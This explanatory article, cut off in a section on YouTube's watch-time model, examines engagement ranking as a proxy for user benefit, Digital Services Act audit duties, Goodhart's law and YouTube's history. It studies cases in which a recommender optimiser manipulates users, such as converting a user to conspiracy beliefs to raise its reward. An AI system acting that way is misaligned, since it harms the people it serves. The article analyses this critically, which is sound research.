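# Engagement as a proxy for user benefit in recommender systems, and what Digital Services Act audits have found

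## Recommender systems, proxy objectives and the duties in the Digital Services Act

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items a user sees on a service such as YouTube, Facebook or TikTok. Large platforms order items mainly by predicted engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, viewing time, likes, comments and reshares. Engagement is used as a proxy for user benefit, which is how much better off the service leaves a user, according to the user's own considered judgement or measured well-being. The Digital Services Act (DSA), a European Union regulation of 2022, requires the largest platforms to assess the harm their services may cause, pay for a yearly independent audit and publish the results.

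Suppose that after a bad week, a user watches four short videos of strangers talking about being lonely, each to the end. The platform logs four completed views, recommends similar videos, and logs her views of those too. It counts her as a satisfied user because she kept watching, but it has no data on whether she felt worse afterwards.

In November 2026, the European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, issued preliminary findings against TikTok. These are provisional charges that the company may contest before any decision, and TikTok disputes them. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the Commission objects that the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, including content about sadness and isolation. It also objects that the system treats repeated watching as "positive signs of interest", according to Bot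 Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), which quotes the longer press release.

### How a feed ranks items

A recommender system builds a feed in three steps. A large platform holds too many items for a detailed model to evaluate each time someone opens the app, so a fast, fairly crude filter first selects candidates, such as posts from friends, videos similar to ones the user has finished, and items popular among people with a similar history. A slower model then predicts what the user would do with each candidate. Finally, the platform combines these predictions into a single ranking score and sorts the candidates by it. Engineers add further rules to this last step, for instance to stop one account from filling the screen, but the score mostly determines the order.

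In its general form the ranking score is a weighted sum:

score(u, i) = w₁ · p₁(u, i) + w₂ · p₂(u, i) + … + wₙ · pₙ(u, i)

Here u is the user, i is the item, each p is the predicted probability that the user takes an action such as liking or sharing the item, and each w is the weight the platform gives that action. On video services, one of the terms is often an expected number of minutes rather than a probability, but the arithmetic is the same. The predictions come from a model trained on past behaviour. Managers choose the weights, usually after experiments on how different weights affect use of the service. A platform can therefore predict behaviour very accurately and still rank items badly for its users, because the ranking also depends on how much weight each action gets.

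As an invented example, suppose the platform gives a weight of 1 to finishing a video, 2 to a like and 10 to a reshare. The model predicts a 60% chance that our user finishes another video about loneliness, a 10% chance that she likes it and a 2% chance that she reshares it, so the video scores 0.60 + 0.20 + 0.20 = 1.00. For a cooking video the chances are 40%, 15% and 2%, so it scores 0.90. The platform shows her the loneliness video first. She finishes it, and the model raises her predicted chance of finishing a similar one to 75%, which raises the next such video's score to 1.15. The cooking video stays at 0.90 because she never saw it, so the model has no new data about it. The gap between the scores has grown from 0.10 to 0.25 because the ranking determined which video she could respond to.

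The platform could add a fourth term to the sum, the predicted probability that the user would say the video was worth her time if someone asked her the next morning. With a weight of 2, and probabilities of 20% for the loneliness video and 50% for the cooking video, the totals become 1.55 and 1.90. The cooking video now ranks first because the platform changed what it counts, although the user and the videos are the same.

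The ranking score is a proxy objective, which means a measurable quantity that a system maximises in place of the goal people care about. If b(u, i) denotes the benefit that user u gets from item i, a quantity nobody observes directly, then sorting by score serves the user as long as items with a higher score also tend to have a higher b. Proxy failure is the case where raising the proxy objective no longer raises the goal, or lowers it. This can happen while every component works as its designers intended. In the example the predictions were right and the sorting was right, so an engineer looking for a fault in the software would not find one. (The general pattern, in which a measure loses its value once people make it a target, goes by the name of Goodhart's law.)

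A proxy can also fail only for some users or in some situations. A score may track benefit quite well for most users and most subjects but poorly for people in a low mood, for late-night use, or for one kind of video. An average over all users would then still look good. The result of any test of such a system therefore depends on whose experience the tester measures and for how long.

### Why platforms rank by engagement

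Engagement data is plentiful because every session yields dozens of observations with no extra effort. Even people who never press a button provide data when they stop on an item, scroll past it or watch it again. A preference that the platform infers from such behaviour is an implicit signal. An explicit signal is one that the user states, such as a survey answer or a click on "not interested". Explicit signals are scarcer, and the people who give them may differ from those who do not.

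Engagement can also be measured quickly. A platform that changes a ranking weight in the morning can see the effect on viewing by the evening. Well-being changes over weeks or months, and for many reasons unrelated to the app, so tuning a feed by it would require long, expensive experiments with uncertain results.

Engagement also earns money for services funded by advertising, because they sell views and clicks, and more viewing time gives them more places to put advertisements. Commission officials have been blunt about this link. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that one official told journalists the TikTok investigation was "addressing a business model" built primarily on user engagement.

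Only the advertising motive amounts to a conflict of interest between platform and user. A public broadcaster with no advertising would still have a reason to rank by behavioural data, because it is cheap and quick to collect. Engagement also gives some indication of what users like. People generally finish videos they like and skip those that bore them, and what they say they want in a survey is not always a better guide. Problems arise when a platform optimises hard for engagement and has no other measure to check it against.

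### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) reserves its strictest duties for very large online platforms and search engines, which are services that have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated as such. This threshold is roughly a tenth of the EU's population, and the Commission must adjust it if the population rises or falls by at least 5% from its 2020 level. The duties stop applying to a service that stays below the threshold for a full year. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, lists a mixed group of designated companies and services that includes Meta, X, Google, TikTok, Temu, Booking.com and Zalando, and notes that the Commission added Roblox and Reddit as platforms, and ChatGPT as a search engine, in August 2026. Amazon and Zalando challenged their designations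 before the EU's General Court, lost, and have appealed.

One duty that bears directly on ranking, Article 27, also binds platforms below the threshold. Platforms must set out in their terms and conditions, in plain language, the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options for changing them. They must give at least the most significant criteria for what the user sees and the reasons for the parameters' relative importance. The criteria correspond roughly to the actions in the formula's sum, but Article 27 requires platforms to give only reasons for the weights, not the numbers. Our user could learn from such a text that her viewing history shapes her feed, but she would be unlikely to learn how much a finished video counts compared with a like, and even less likely to learn whether anyone had checked that finished videos are good for her.

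Article 38 adds that very large platforms must offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, specifies that users should find this choice directly in the interface where the recommendations appear. The duty is useful but limited. Platforms may keep the profiled feed as the default, and the proxy objective can remain because a feed without profiling can still rank by engagement. For example, a list of the videos that everyone in the country watched longest this week ranks purely by engagement without profiling the individual user.

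The core of the regime lies in Articles 34 and 35. Under Article 34, very large platforms must "diligently identify, analyse and assess" systemic risks that stem from the design, functioning or use of their services. A systemic risk is any harm within four groups that the article lists:

- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, among them free expression, privacy, the rights of the child and a high level of consumer protection;
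- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects on minors, on public health and in connection with gender-based violence, as well as "serious negative consequences" for someone's physical and mental well-being.

When assessing these risks, a platform must consider whether and how certain factors influence them, the first of which is the design of its recommender systems. The assessment must reflect the severity and probability of each risk. Platforms must repeat it at least once a year and before launching any function likely to have a critical impact on the risks.

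Article 35 requires platforms to mitigate the risks they identify under Article 34 with "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures tailored to those risks. It lists eleven kinds of measure that mitigation "may include, where applicable", one of which is testing and adapting recommender systems. A platform that finds a risk in its feed is therefore free, at least in the first instance, to respond with better moderation, parental controls or an awareness campaign and leave the ranking weights unchanged, provided that it can defend the choice as effective. The corresponding recital goes somewhat further and states that providers may need to "correct the criteria used in their recommendations", which is the closest the regulation comes to addressing the ranking objective itself.

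Under Article 37, an independent organisation must audit the platform at least once a year, at the platform's expense. The audit covers compliance with the due diligence duties, including those just described, and with any commitments under codes of conduct. The auditor may not have sold the platform other services on the same matters in the previous twelve months, may not audit it for more than ten years running, and may not accept a fee that depends on the outcome. The platform must give the auditor access to its data and premises and answer questions. According to the recitals, auditors should have the technical competence to audit algorithms and, where appropriate, access to data about them.

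The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) supplements Article 37 with rules on how to perform the audits. For each audit, the auditor gives an opinion. According to the summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, "positive" means that the platform complies, "positive with comments" means that it complies but the auditor has remarks or suggestions, and "negative" means that it does not comply. An auditor who cannot reach a verdict on some element must explain why in a disclaimer of opinion. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research institute at Georgetown University, reviewed the first round in *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025). It notes that the Delegated Regulation recommends no standard definitions, methods or datasets, and that each platform and auditor has largely used its own approach.

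The Commission enforces these duties. It can request information, open an investigation, issue preliminary findings and then adopt a decision. If the decision finds a breach, the Commission can fine the platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover and order it to change its practices, as Peers sets out. A platform can avoid the fine by agreeing to binding commitments before the decision.

### From assessment to publication

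The duties follow a yearly cycle. They begin to apply four months after the Commission notifies a platform of its designation, and the first risk assessment is due by the same date. For Reddit and Roblox, which were designated in August 2026, that date falls in December 2026. They must also undergo an audit at least once a year. If an auditor delivers its first report in December 2027 and the opinion is not "positive", the platform has one month to adopt an audit implementation report, which sets out how it will act on the auditor's recommendations or justifies not following them.

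As the last step, Article 42 requires the platform to publish the results of the risk assessment, the mitigation measures, the audit report and the implementation report within three months of receiving the audit report. In the example, the deadline would be March 2028, about fifteen months after the first assessment. The platform may remove passages that it considers confidential or a security risk. The Commission and the national regulator in the platform's home country receive each document in full, without undue delay after its completion, so the long wait affects researchers and the public more than it affects enforcers.

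In the first round, nineteen platforms and search engines published their reports in late 2024, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute. The assessments by Snap and Google dated from August 2023, more than a year earlier. Platforms retrain their models and adjust their weights at much shorter intervals, so a feed has probably changed by the time outsiders can read an assessment of it.

### What the law tests, and what it leaves out

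Articles 34 and 35 require a platform to assess a list of harms diligently and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. Neither article uses the word "engagement" or requires the ranking score to track user benefit. No provision requires a platform to state what its feed maximises, to measure how closely that quantity matches what users would endorse on reflection, or to show that increasing it gives users more of what they would endorse.

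The two standards differ most clearly on mild harm. If a feed causes most of its users to lose half an hour of sleep and feel faintly annoyed with themselves, that is proxy failure on a very large scale by the definition above. But it is hardly a "serious" consequence for any single user's physical or mental well-being. Lost benefit is even harder to cover. If different weights would have left everyone better off, but the present ones make no one ill, there is no negative effect to include in the assessment.

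The list of risks could still cover such cases. The qualifier "serious" applies to the well-being of the person, but not to negative effects on public health or on minors, which appear in the same sentence. A small loss of sleep across tens of millions of people is arguably a matter of public health. Such cases might also fall under consumer protection. In the TikTok case, the Commission has already taken the view that a feed which responds to engagement can breach both articles through its effect on mental health. The gap therefore concerns what platforms must measure on their own initiative more than what a determined enforcer could argue.

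The regulation requires little measurement of recommender systems. Article 42 requires very large platforms to report every six months how many content moderators they employ for each official EU language and how accurate their automated moderation is, but it requires no comparable figure for recommender systems. The recitals encourage providers to test their assumptions with the groups most affected, including through surveys and focus groups "as appropriate". A survey could reveal that people regret what they watch, but recitals only guide the interpretation of the articles and create no duties of their own.

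The Digital Services Act lists harms instead of making user benefit the legal standard, which would require someone to decide what is good for each user. Preferably, a public authority should not make that decision for feeds full of news, politics and jokes. Article 35 requires platforms to consider how their measures affect fundamental rights, and the recitals single out freedom of expression. A list of harms also gives the regulator something definite to enforce and leaves people free to use their time in ways that don't benefit them. The drawback is that a proxy failure enters the assessment only if it takes the form of a listed harm and the platform, which chooses the methods, looks for it in that form.

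A test of whether ranking scores match user benefit could avoid paternalism by relying on users' own answers. A platform could ask a random sample of users the next day which of the items they saw were worth their time, and compare the answers with the scores. It could also randomly assign some users to different ranking weights and follow both groups for several months. As a step in this direction, the Knight-Georgetown Institute proposes that risk assessments include product teams' goals and the aggregated results of their experiments, so that outsiders can see whether growth targets are compatible with risk prevention. Companies already have much of this information, and the Commission can demand it under Article 40, which entitles it to an explanation of the design, logic, functioning and testing of a recommender system. But platforms have no standing obligation to produce a comparison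 of scores and benefit every year.

The rules protecting children have started to move towards regulating what recommender systems optimise for. Article 28 requires platforms accessible to minors, except those run by the smallest firms, to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for minors. In July 2025 the Commission published more than 60 pages of guidelines on how to do so. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) describes how they extend to the adaptation of recommender systems. The Knight-Georgetown Institute regards the guidelines as the first regulatory framework to separate implicit engagement signals from explicit user input. The guidelines recommend that what users state about their feed should have a "lasting impact" on it. Platforms may take the listed measures to comply with Article 28, or try to comply by other means.

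The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would turn part of this into law. According to Martin, it would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. The effect will depend largely on how "solely" is interpreted, because a platform could add another signal with too little weight to change the ranking. In the worked example above, the survey term reversed the order of the two videos because it had a weight of 2. With a weight of 0.1, the scores would have been 1.17 and 0.95, and the loneliness video would have stayed on top even though the ranking no longer relied on engagement alone.

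## Theory: when maximising engagement stops serving users

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers try to use it for control. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) notes that the more familiar wording of Goodhart's law, about measures that become targets, comes from Strathern in 1997. The paper also retells the story of a rat extermination programme in French-colonial Hanoi, in which officials paid a bounty for rat tails, so rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

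Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four variants, which often occur together. Each has a plausible counterpart in a feed:

- Regressional: the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for noise. A video may rank well because many people left it running while they cooked.
- Extremal: optimisation pushes into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. Viewing time might go with enjoyment up to an hour an evening, and with lost sleep at five hours.
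- Causal: an intervention raises the proxy without touching whatever linked it to the goal. People who like a video tend to watch another, but autoplay can raise the number of videos watched without anyone liking them more.
- Adversarial: other people with their own goals exploit the proxy, as the rat catchers did. If a platform rewards comments, people who post there can start quarrels.

### What imperfect correlation costs

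In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 items, engagement and benefit each follow a standard normal distribution, so the average item scores 0 on both, and the correlation between them is 0.5. Grossmann (2022) calculates in *Distribution of the maximum of random variables* that the highest of 1,000 draws from this distribution has an expected value of about 3.24. The most engaging item therefore has an expected benefit of 0.5 × 3.24, or about 1.6. A platform that could observe benefit directly would pick the most beneficial item, which has an expected benefit of about 3.2.

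Ranking by engagement thus loses half of the available benefit, but the user still gets something much better than the average item. A larger pool doesn't change this. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) derives an approximation formula that gives about 4.87 for the highest of a million draws, so the most engaging of a million items would have an expected benefit of about 2.4. The benefit and the shortfall have both grown from 1.6 to 2.4.

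This example shows only the regressional variant, and it is debatable whether that variant belongs under Goodhart's law. A forum post, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, objects that the original law does not seem to be about this, and the objection has some merit because nothing in the example collapses. The regressional variant is also the easiest to correct, according to *Embedded Agency* (2019), since anyone who knows how noisy the proxy is can discount it. But discounting every score by half does not change the order of the items, so a better ranking needs a second measure. If the platform adds a survey answer that also correlates at 0.5 with benefit, with errors unrelated to those in engagement, the top item's expected benefit rises from 1.6 to about 2.05.

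All of this assumes that the relationship between engagement and benefit holds at the extremes. Suppose one of the 1,000 items is bait, with an engagement of 10 and a benefit of −1. The correlation across the pool falls only from 0.50 to 0.47, but the benefit of the top-ranked item falls from 1.6 to −1. An auditor who checked only the average correlation would miss the change. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that, in general, the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often very large gaps occur. The paper distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful.

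Maximising engagement therefore harms users only if some mechanism makes the most engaging items or sessions worse for them. Theorists have described at least three such mechanisms: users act on impulse, engagement doesn't capture some things they value, and the feed changes what they want.

### Users who watch more than they want

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips, although the guest who emptied it may be hoping the host will take it away. The paper's model splits the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and treats the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones. Each item appeals to the impulsive self with probability p, which the paper calls moreishness. If the item appeals, the user moves on to the next one without considering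 whether to stop. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to continue.

A session then has two phases. At first the reflective self still gains from the content. Each item is worth v on average and costs W, the value of doing something else with the time. After each item the reflective self remains interested with probability q, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. Then she has had enough, but she keeps going for as long as impulse carries her, which is p/(1 − p) further items on average. These give her nothing and still cost W each. Adding the two phases gives:

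net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and stays away if the net benefit would be negative. With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the formulas give the following results as the platform selects more moreish content:

| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed per session | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
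| 0.50 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

A platform that maximises session length settles at p = 0.83, where the user's viewing has doubled and she no longer benefits from it. If the platform pushes p any further, she quits abruptly. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why some of the heaviest users announce that they are deleting their accounts.

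The platform cannot detect the problem from session length. Suppose sessions grow from five items to eight. If the content has become more lastingly interesting (q has risen to 0.875), her benefit has risen from 5 to 8. If the content has become more moreish (p has risen to 0.75), her benefit has fallen from 5 to 2, even though the viewing data are the same as in the first case.

Users can benefit from more moreish items if those items are also better. If v rises by 0.1 for every 0.1 increase in p, the user's benefit climbs from 5 to about 6.5 at p = 0.55. It then falls, reaching zero near p = 0.90, where the session has stretched to 14.5 items. A platform on this path would have good early evidence that raising engagement helps users, but would be wrong to rely on it past that peak.

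This model generously assumes that the user foresees what a visit will be worth, so she never ends up worse off than without the platform. Net harm in this framework requires people to misjudge their own self-control. For example, a user who believes that p is 0.75 when it is really 0.90 expects a net benefit of 2, opens the app, watches 14 items and ends up with a net benefit of −4.

Platforms could also use the model to design tests that would work. If users say they wanted to watch five items but watched eight, the three extra items imply p = 0.75. Surveys after each session can show whether longer sessions leave people more satisfied. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that benefit declines with session length beyond some point when impulse outlasts interest (p greater than q). Interface changes are also informative. If many users leave as soon as the feed suggests a break, impulse was probably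 keeping them there.

### Proxies that leave something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study what happens when an objective omits some of the things that matter, without assuming a divided self. In their model, the state of the world has L attributes, and a person, the principal, always prefers more of each. Limited resources force trade-offs between attributes. The principal gives a machine an objective that includes only some of them, and the machine keeps changing the state of the world to increase that objective.

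Their worked example is a feed whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designer puts only revenue and engagement quality into the objective because they are easier to measure. Suppose the feed starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement quality and 7 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. Shifting resources towards the two measured attributes helps at first, and at 5 units of each attribute the total is 20. But the objective keeps rising beyond that point, until revenue and engagement quality reach about 7.1 each and the other two fall to zero. The total is then about 14.1, which is less than at the start.

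The loss stops there because, with squares, pushing an attribute below zero frees no further resources. In the general model it does, and the damage can be unlimited. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimisation drives utility below any level one cares to name, whichever attributes the objective includes and whatever algorithm does the optimising, under two conditions:

- For every level of utility, the set of feasible states that reach it is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
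- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. If it has a floor that people can live with, the loss is limited.

Compactness holds, for example, under diminishing returns, when each attribute adds to utility separately, each unit of it uses at least some minimum amount of resources, and the utility it adds per unit of resource falls steadily toward zero as the attribute grows.

Feeds plausibly have diminishing returns, since a third hour of video is usually worth less than the first. The condition on the floor is harder to judge, because a dull evening is tolerable but sleep and mental health can fall a long way. The theorem also describes what happens in the limit when a fixed objective is optimised endlessly, whereas real platforms often change their objectives. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that such changes can restore steady improvement if the designer keeps choosing the attributes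 that matter most in the current state, and if the machine wastes no resources and moves slowly relative to the updates. But this remedy assumes that the designer can see the whole state, including the attributes left out of the objective, so a company that does not measure its users' well-being cannot apply it.

An objective can also go wrong by rewarding a step towards the goal as well as the goal itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs an example in which a system earns a large reward for reaching a goal, and the proxy adds a twentieth of that reward for being at an intermediate step. After reaching the goal, the system must spend a long time in an ordinary state, so it earns a higher average proxy reward by staying at the intermediate step forever. The proof covers only this example, but the parallel with feeds is close, because a click is a step towards reading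 something worthwhile and engagement ranking rewards the click itself.

### Feeds that change what users want

So far the user's preferences have stayed fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies systems that can change the preferences used to evaluate them. In the paper's example, a system can show conspiracy content to a user named Bob, who does not want it. The first exposure scores −100 by his preferences at the time, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later exposure at +100. The total is zero after two exposures and positive after three. A system that maximises the total of Bob's ratings as he gives them, and plans more than two steps ahead, will therefore always convert him.

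The accompanying theorem is more general, although it covers only simple cases with two sets of preferences, where a change from the first to the second is permanent. A system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change if the best average reward after it exceeds the best average reward without it. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning (a method in which software learns by trial and error to maximise total reward) implicitly have this objective, because they add up engagement as it occurs.

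*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulated users who drift towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. It compared a recommender that maximises immediate engagement with one that maximises engagement over the whole interaction. The second recommender achieved more engagement (7.49 against 5.71), but its recommendations scored lower when judged by users' initial preferences (−0.08 against 1.99). When the researchers penalised it for moving users away from their initial preferences and from the drift they would show under random recommendations, its engagement fell to 5.28 and its score by initial preferences rose to 6.21.

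The simulation shows that the incentive can operate, but gives little evidence of how often it does. The researchers chose a set-up in which a long-horizon system would act on the incentive, and they noted that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence on preferences occurs in practice.

This mechanism is a problem for any test that relies on users' own answers. A survey would detect the overlong sessions in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues because, on reflection, the user knows she has watched too much. But Bob, asked after his conversion, would say that his time was well spent. Asking him beforehand doesn't fully solve this, since people also change their minds for good reasons. The 2024 paper compares eight rules for deciding which version of a person's preferences should count, and finds that each either permits undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious to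 be useful. A tester can at least record users' preferences before and after they use a feed, and compare the change with that in a group who used a different feed.

### Whose proxy has failed

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect relative to a goal "which the optimizer intends". By that definition, engagement fails as a proxy only if it stops tracking something the company intended. Suppose the platform in the table above earns one cent per item viewed. Raising p from 0 to 0.83 doubles its revenue per session and removes all of the user's benefit, but this is not a Goodhart effect if the company's goal was revenue.

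Engagement ranking can be called an alignment failure only after specifying whom the system should be aligned with. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave this open, since their principal may be "the user, system designer, or company". In their feed example, the designer values community well-being. If the designer cared only about revenue and engagement quality, the machine's objective would be complete and the theorem would not apply.

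The term fits without qualification when a company means to serve its users but its ranking system fails to do so. Kleinberg and colleagues model a platform that wants only to make users happy but takes viewing as a sign of happiness, and its users still end up with zero benefit. When a company wants revenue and gets it, the system is aligned with its owner, and the conflict is between the company and its users. Such a case suggests that optimisation makes an old conflict of interest worse for the weaker party, and is poor evidence that engineers struggle to make software pursue the goals they intend.

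The distinction matters for remedies. A well-meaning company would use a better measure of benefit, while a company that wants revenue needs a reason to give some of it up, such as a legal duty. Most companies presumably have mixed motives, and no model can reveal the mixture. The harm to users is the same either way. The definition of proxy failure given at the outset takes user benefit as the goal, so it covers both cases. The risk assessment duties in the Digital Services Act also cover both, because they apply whatever the company intended.

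### The defence from revealed preference

Defenders of engagement ranking can appeal to what economists call revealed preference, the idea that people's choices show what they value. On this view, a user who watches ten videos has shown that she prefers them to the alternatives, and an outsider who calls her viewing harmful is substituting his own taste for hers. There is evidence that ranking by behaviour helps people. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment in which Donnelly and colleagues found that personalised rankings brought consumers substantial, if uneven, gains over a uniform bestseller ranking. But economists usually infer such gains from what people choose, so the result may partly assume what defenders need to prove, that people choose what they value. The same paper cites Anwar and Hardt, who show formally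 that a recommender can exploit the gap between what tempts users and what serves them.

According to Kleinberg and colleagues, the defence holds when no content is very moreish and all items have roughly equal value. Maximising engagement then brings users close to the best they could get. If moreishness, p, never exceeds 0.1 and values stay between 1.95 and 2.05, their bound limits the loss to about 0.7 out of a possible 5. If p can reach 0.75, the bound exceeds 5 and so provides no guarantee.

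Their model also distinguishes opening the app from watching the next item, which the defence treats as the same kind of choice. Opening the app is a considered decision, so it shows that the user expects some benefit from the visit, whereas watching the next item may reflect only an impulse. Even the decision to open the app shows only that she expects the feed to be better than staying away, and a different ranking could still be far better for her.

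Maximising engagement can also fail users who have no problem with self-control. Suppose a user with consistent preferences wants to learn how to fix a tap. Two clear videos worth 4 each would give her a net benefit of 6, while ten padded ones worth 1.5 each would give her 5. She would willingly watch either series, but she can choose only from what the feed offers, and a platform that ranks by viewing would show her the padded one. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) likewise distinguishes engagement from utility for a user who always picks the best item from a list of popular items, niche items or both.

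The other models add two limits. A user's choices do not reflect effects on other people, so community well-being can decline while everyone watches what they like. If the feed has changed what a user wants, as with Bob, their later choices reflect the new preferences and are not enough to determine whether the change was good for them.

### The defence from retention

The other defence is that engagement can mislead in the short run, but users correct it by leaving. A company that wants people to come back next year has to give them something worthwhile. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models users who return more often when the value of what they see exceeds a natural rate of decay, return less often when it does not, and leave for good if the quality stays low. Interest also wears out with extended use, so a platform that wants to keep its users in the long run has its own reasons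 to suggest a break.

In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the threat of leaving protects users only up to a point. Suppose the earlier example also included an equal number of people with better things to do, for whom W is 1.25. They would quit once sessions exceeded eight items. A platform that looked only at session length among its remaining users would still extend sessions to ten items and lose them. A platform that counted total viewing across everybody would stop at eight, because an average of 8 items per person is more than the average of 5 it would get if half of them left. The original users would then keep a net benefit of 2, which is more than zero but well below the 5 they could have had, and the newcomers would have a net benefit of zero.

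Optimising for the long run also has mixed effects when preferences can change. Carroll and colleagues describe a feed in which clickbait raises engagement today but erodes trust later. A system that optimises one step ahead always chooses clickbait, while one with a longer horizon avoids it, which supports the defence. But a longer horizon also makes it worthwhile to convert Bob, and in the simulation the long-horizon system did worse by users' original preferences. A platform that replaces daily engagement with yearly retention may eliminate clickbait but strengthen its incentive to change users' preferences.

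Retention protects users least when they have little else to do. If W is 0.5 because the user in the example would be lonely on an evening without the app, she keeps coming back until her sessions reach 20 items, whereas someone with W = 1 would leave at 10. Users with the worst alternatives are the last to leave, so the fact that they stay is weak evidence that the feed is good for them.

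## YouTube's engineering record: from clicks to watch time to satisfaction surveys

YouTube has changed what its recommender system maximises several times since 2011, and its engineers have explained the main changes in blog posts and conference papers. These documents are good evidence of what the company was optimising for and which failures its staff noticed, but weak evidence of how much harm those failures did, because YouTube chose what to measure and mostly reported percentage changes in its own metrics.

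### From clicks to watch time

In its early days YouTube recommended one list of popular videos to everyone, and few people watched them. It later personalised its recommendations but still ranked them to attract views. In *Why We Focus on Watch Time* (2012), YouTube conceded that this had rewarded videos for drawing clicks even when viewers soon left, and gave thumbnails showing cleavage as an example. (A thumbnail is the still picture that advertises a video.)

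*On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), a YouTube blog post by vice president of engineering Cristos Goodrow, describes a viewer looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match. The thumbnail suggests footage, but the video shows someone in a bedroom talking about the match, and so does the next one. A system that counts clicks would record six successes if the viewer opened five such videos before finding the footage, but only one if its first recommendation had been right.

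In March 2012 YouTube began ranking suggested videos by watch time. *YouTube search, now optimized for time watched* (2012) announced the same change for search results later that year. According to Goodrow, views immediately fell by 20%, while the post on watch time reported an immediate rise in viewing time. These changes suggest that many of the lost views were clicks on videos people did not want, so watch time was probably a better proxy than clicks. But the same changes would also occur if the system replaced short videos that people liked with longer ones.

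Uploaders soon tried to exploit the new measure. Some shortened their videos so that more viewers would reach the end, and others lengthened theirs to collect more minutes. YouTube told both groups that these changes might backfire, because the company was "optimizing for how a video contributes to a longer viewing session", including whatever the viewer watched next.

YouTube cited both viewer satisfaction and commercial growth as reasons for the change. It wrote in its post that more viewing by users "signals to us that they're happier with the content they've found", the same inference that Kleinberg and colleagues build into their model of a well-meaning platform. YouTube also mentioned more revenue for people who make videos. It compared itself with television, which the average household watched for several hours a day, and concluded that it had "a lot of growing to do".

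### A billion hours a day

In 2013 YouTube set a "big, hairy, audacious goal" of one billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, as Dinzeo reported in *YouTube executive pressed about 1-billion-hour watch time goal at Calif. trial* (2026). A year earlier, people had been watching just over 4 billion hours a month, or roughly 133 million a day, so the goal meant multiplying viewing by about seven and a half.

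YouTube claimed growth of 50% a year after the 2012 change, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*. When Goodrow later appeared on the Lex Fridman Podcast, the host said YouTube had about 1.9 billion users who watched more than a billion hours a day, an average of about 32 minutes per user.

A watch-time target gives equal weight to an hour spent learning to fix a tap and a fifth hour spent staying up because the viewer can't stop watching.

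### How the 2016 model predicts watch time

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes a neural network that ranks candidate videos by expected watch time per impression, where an impression is one showing of a video to one user. Most impressions end without a click, so this number averages many zeros with a few long views.

The ranking network uses logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome such as a click. The method estimates the odds of the outcome, which are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Covington and colleagues changed how much each training example counts. An impression without a click counts once, while an impression with a click counts as many times as the number of seconds the user watched. For N impressions and k clicks, the odds become:

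odds = total seconds watched / (N − k) = mean seconds per impression × 1 / (1 − k/N)

Suppose YouTube shows a video 1,000 times, and 20 people click on it and watch for 300 seconds each. The total is 6,000 seconds, or a true mean of 6.0 seconds per impression. The weighted odds are 6,000 divided by the 980 impressions without a click, or 6.12, which is only 2% too high. When the trained network ranks videos for a user, it outputs these odds as its estimate of watch time.

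The approximation works only if clicks are rare. In *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression*, the blogger srome simulated a case in which half of all impressions led to a click. The method estimated a mean watch time of 12.6 seconds, but the true mean was 6.3 seconds.

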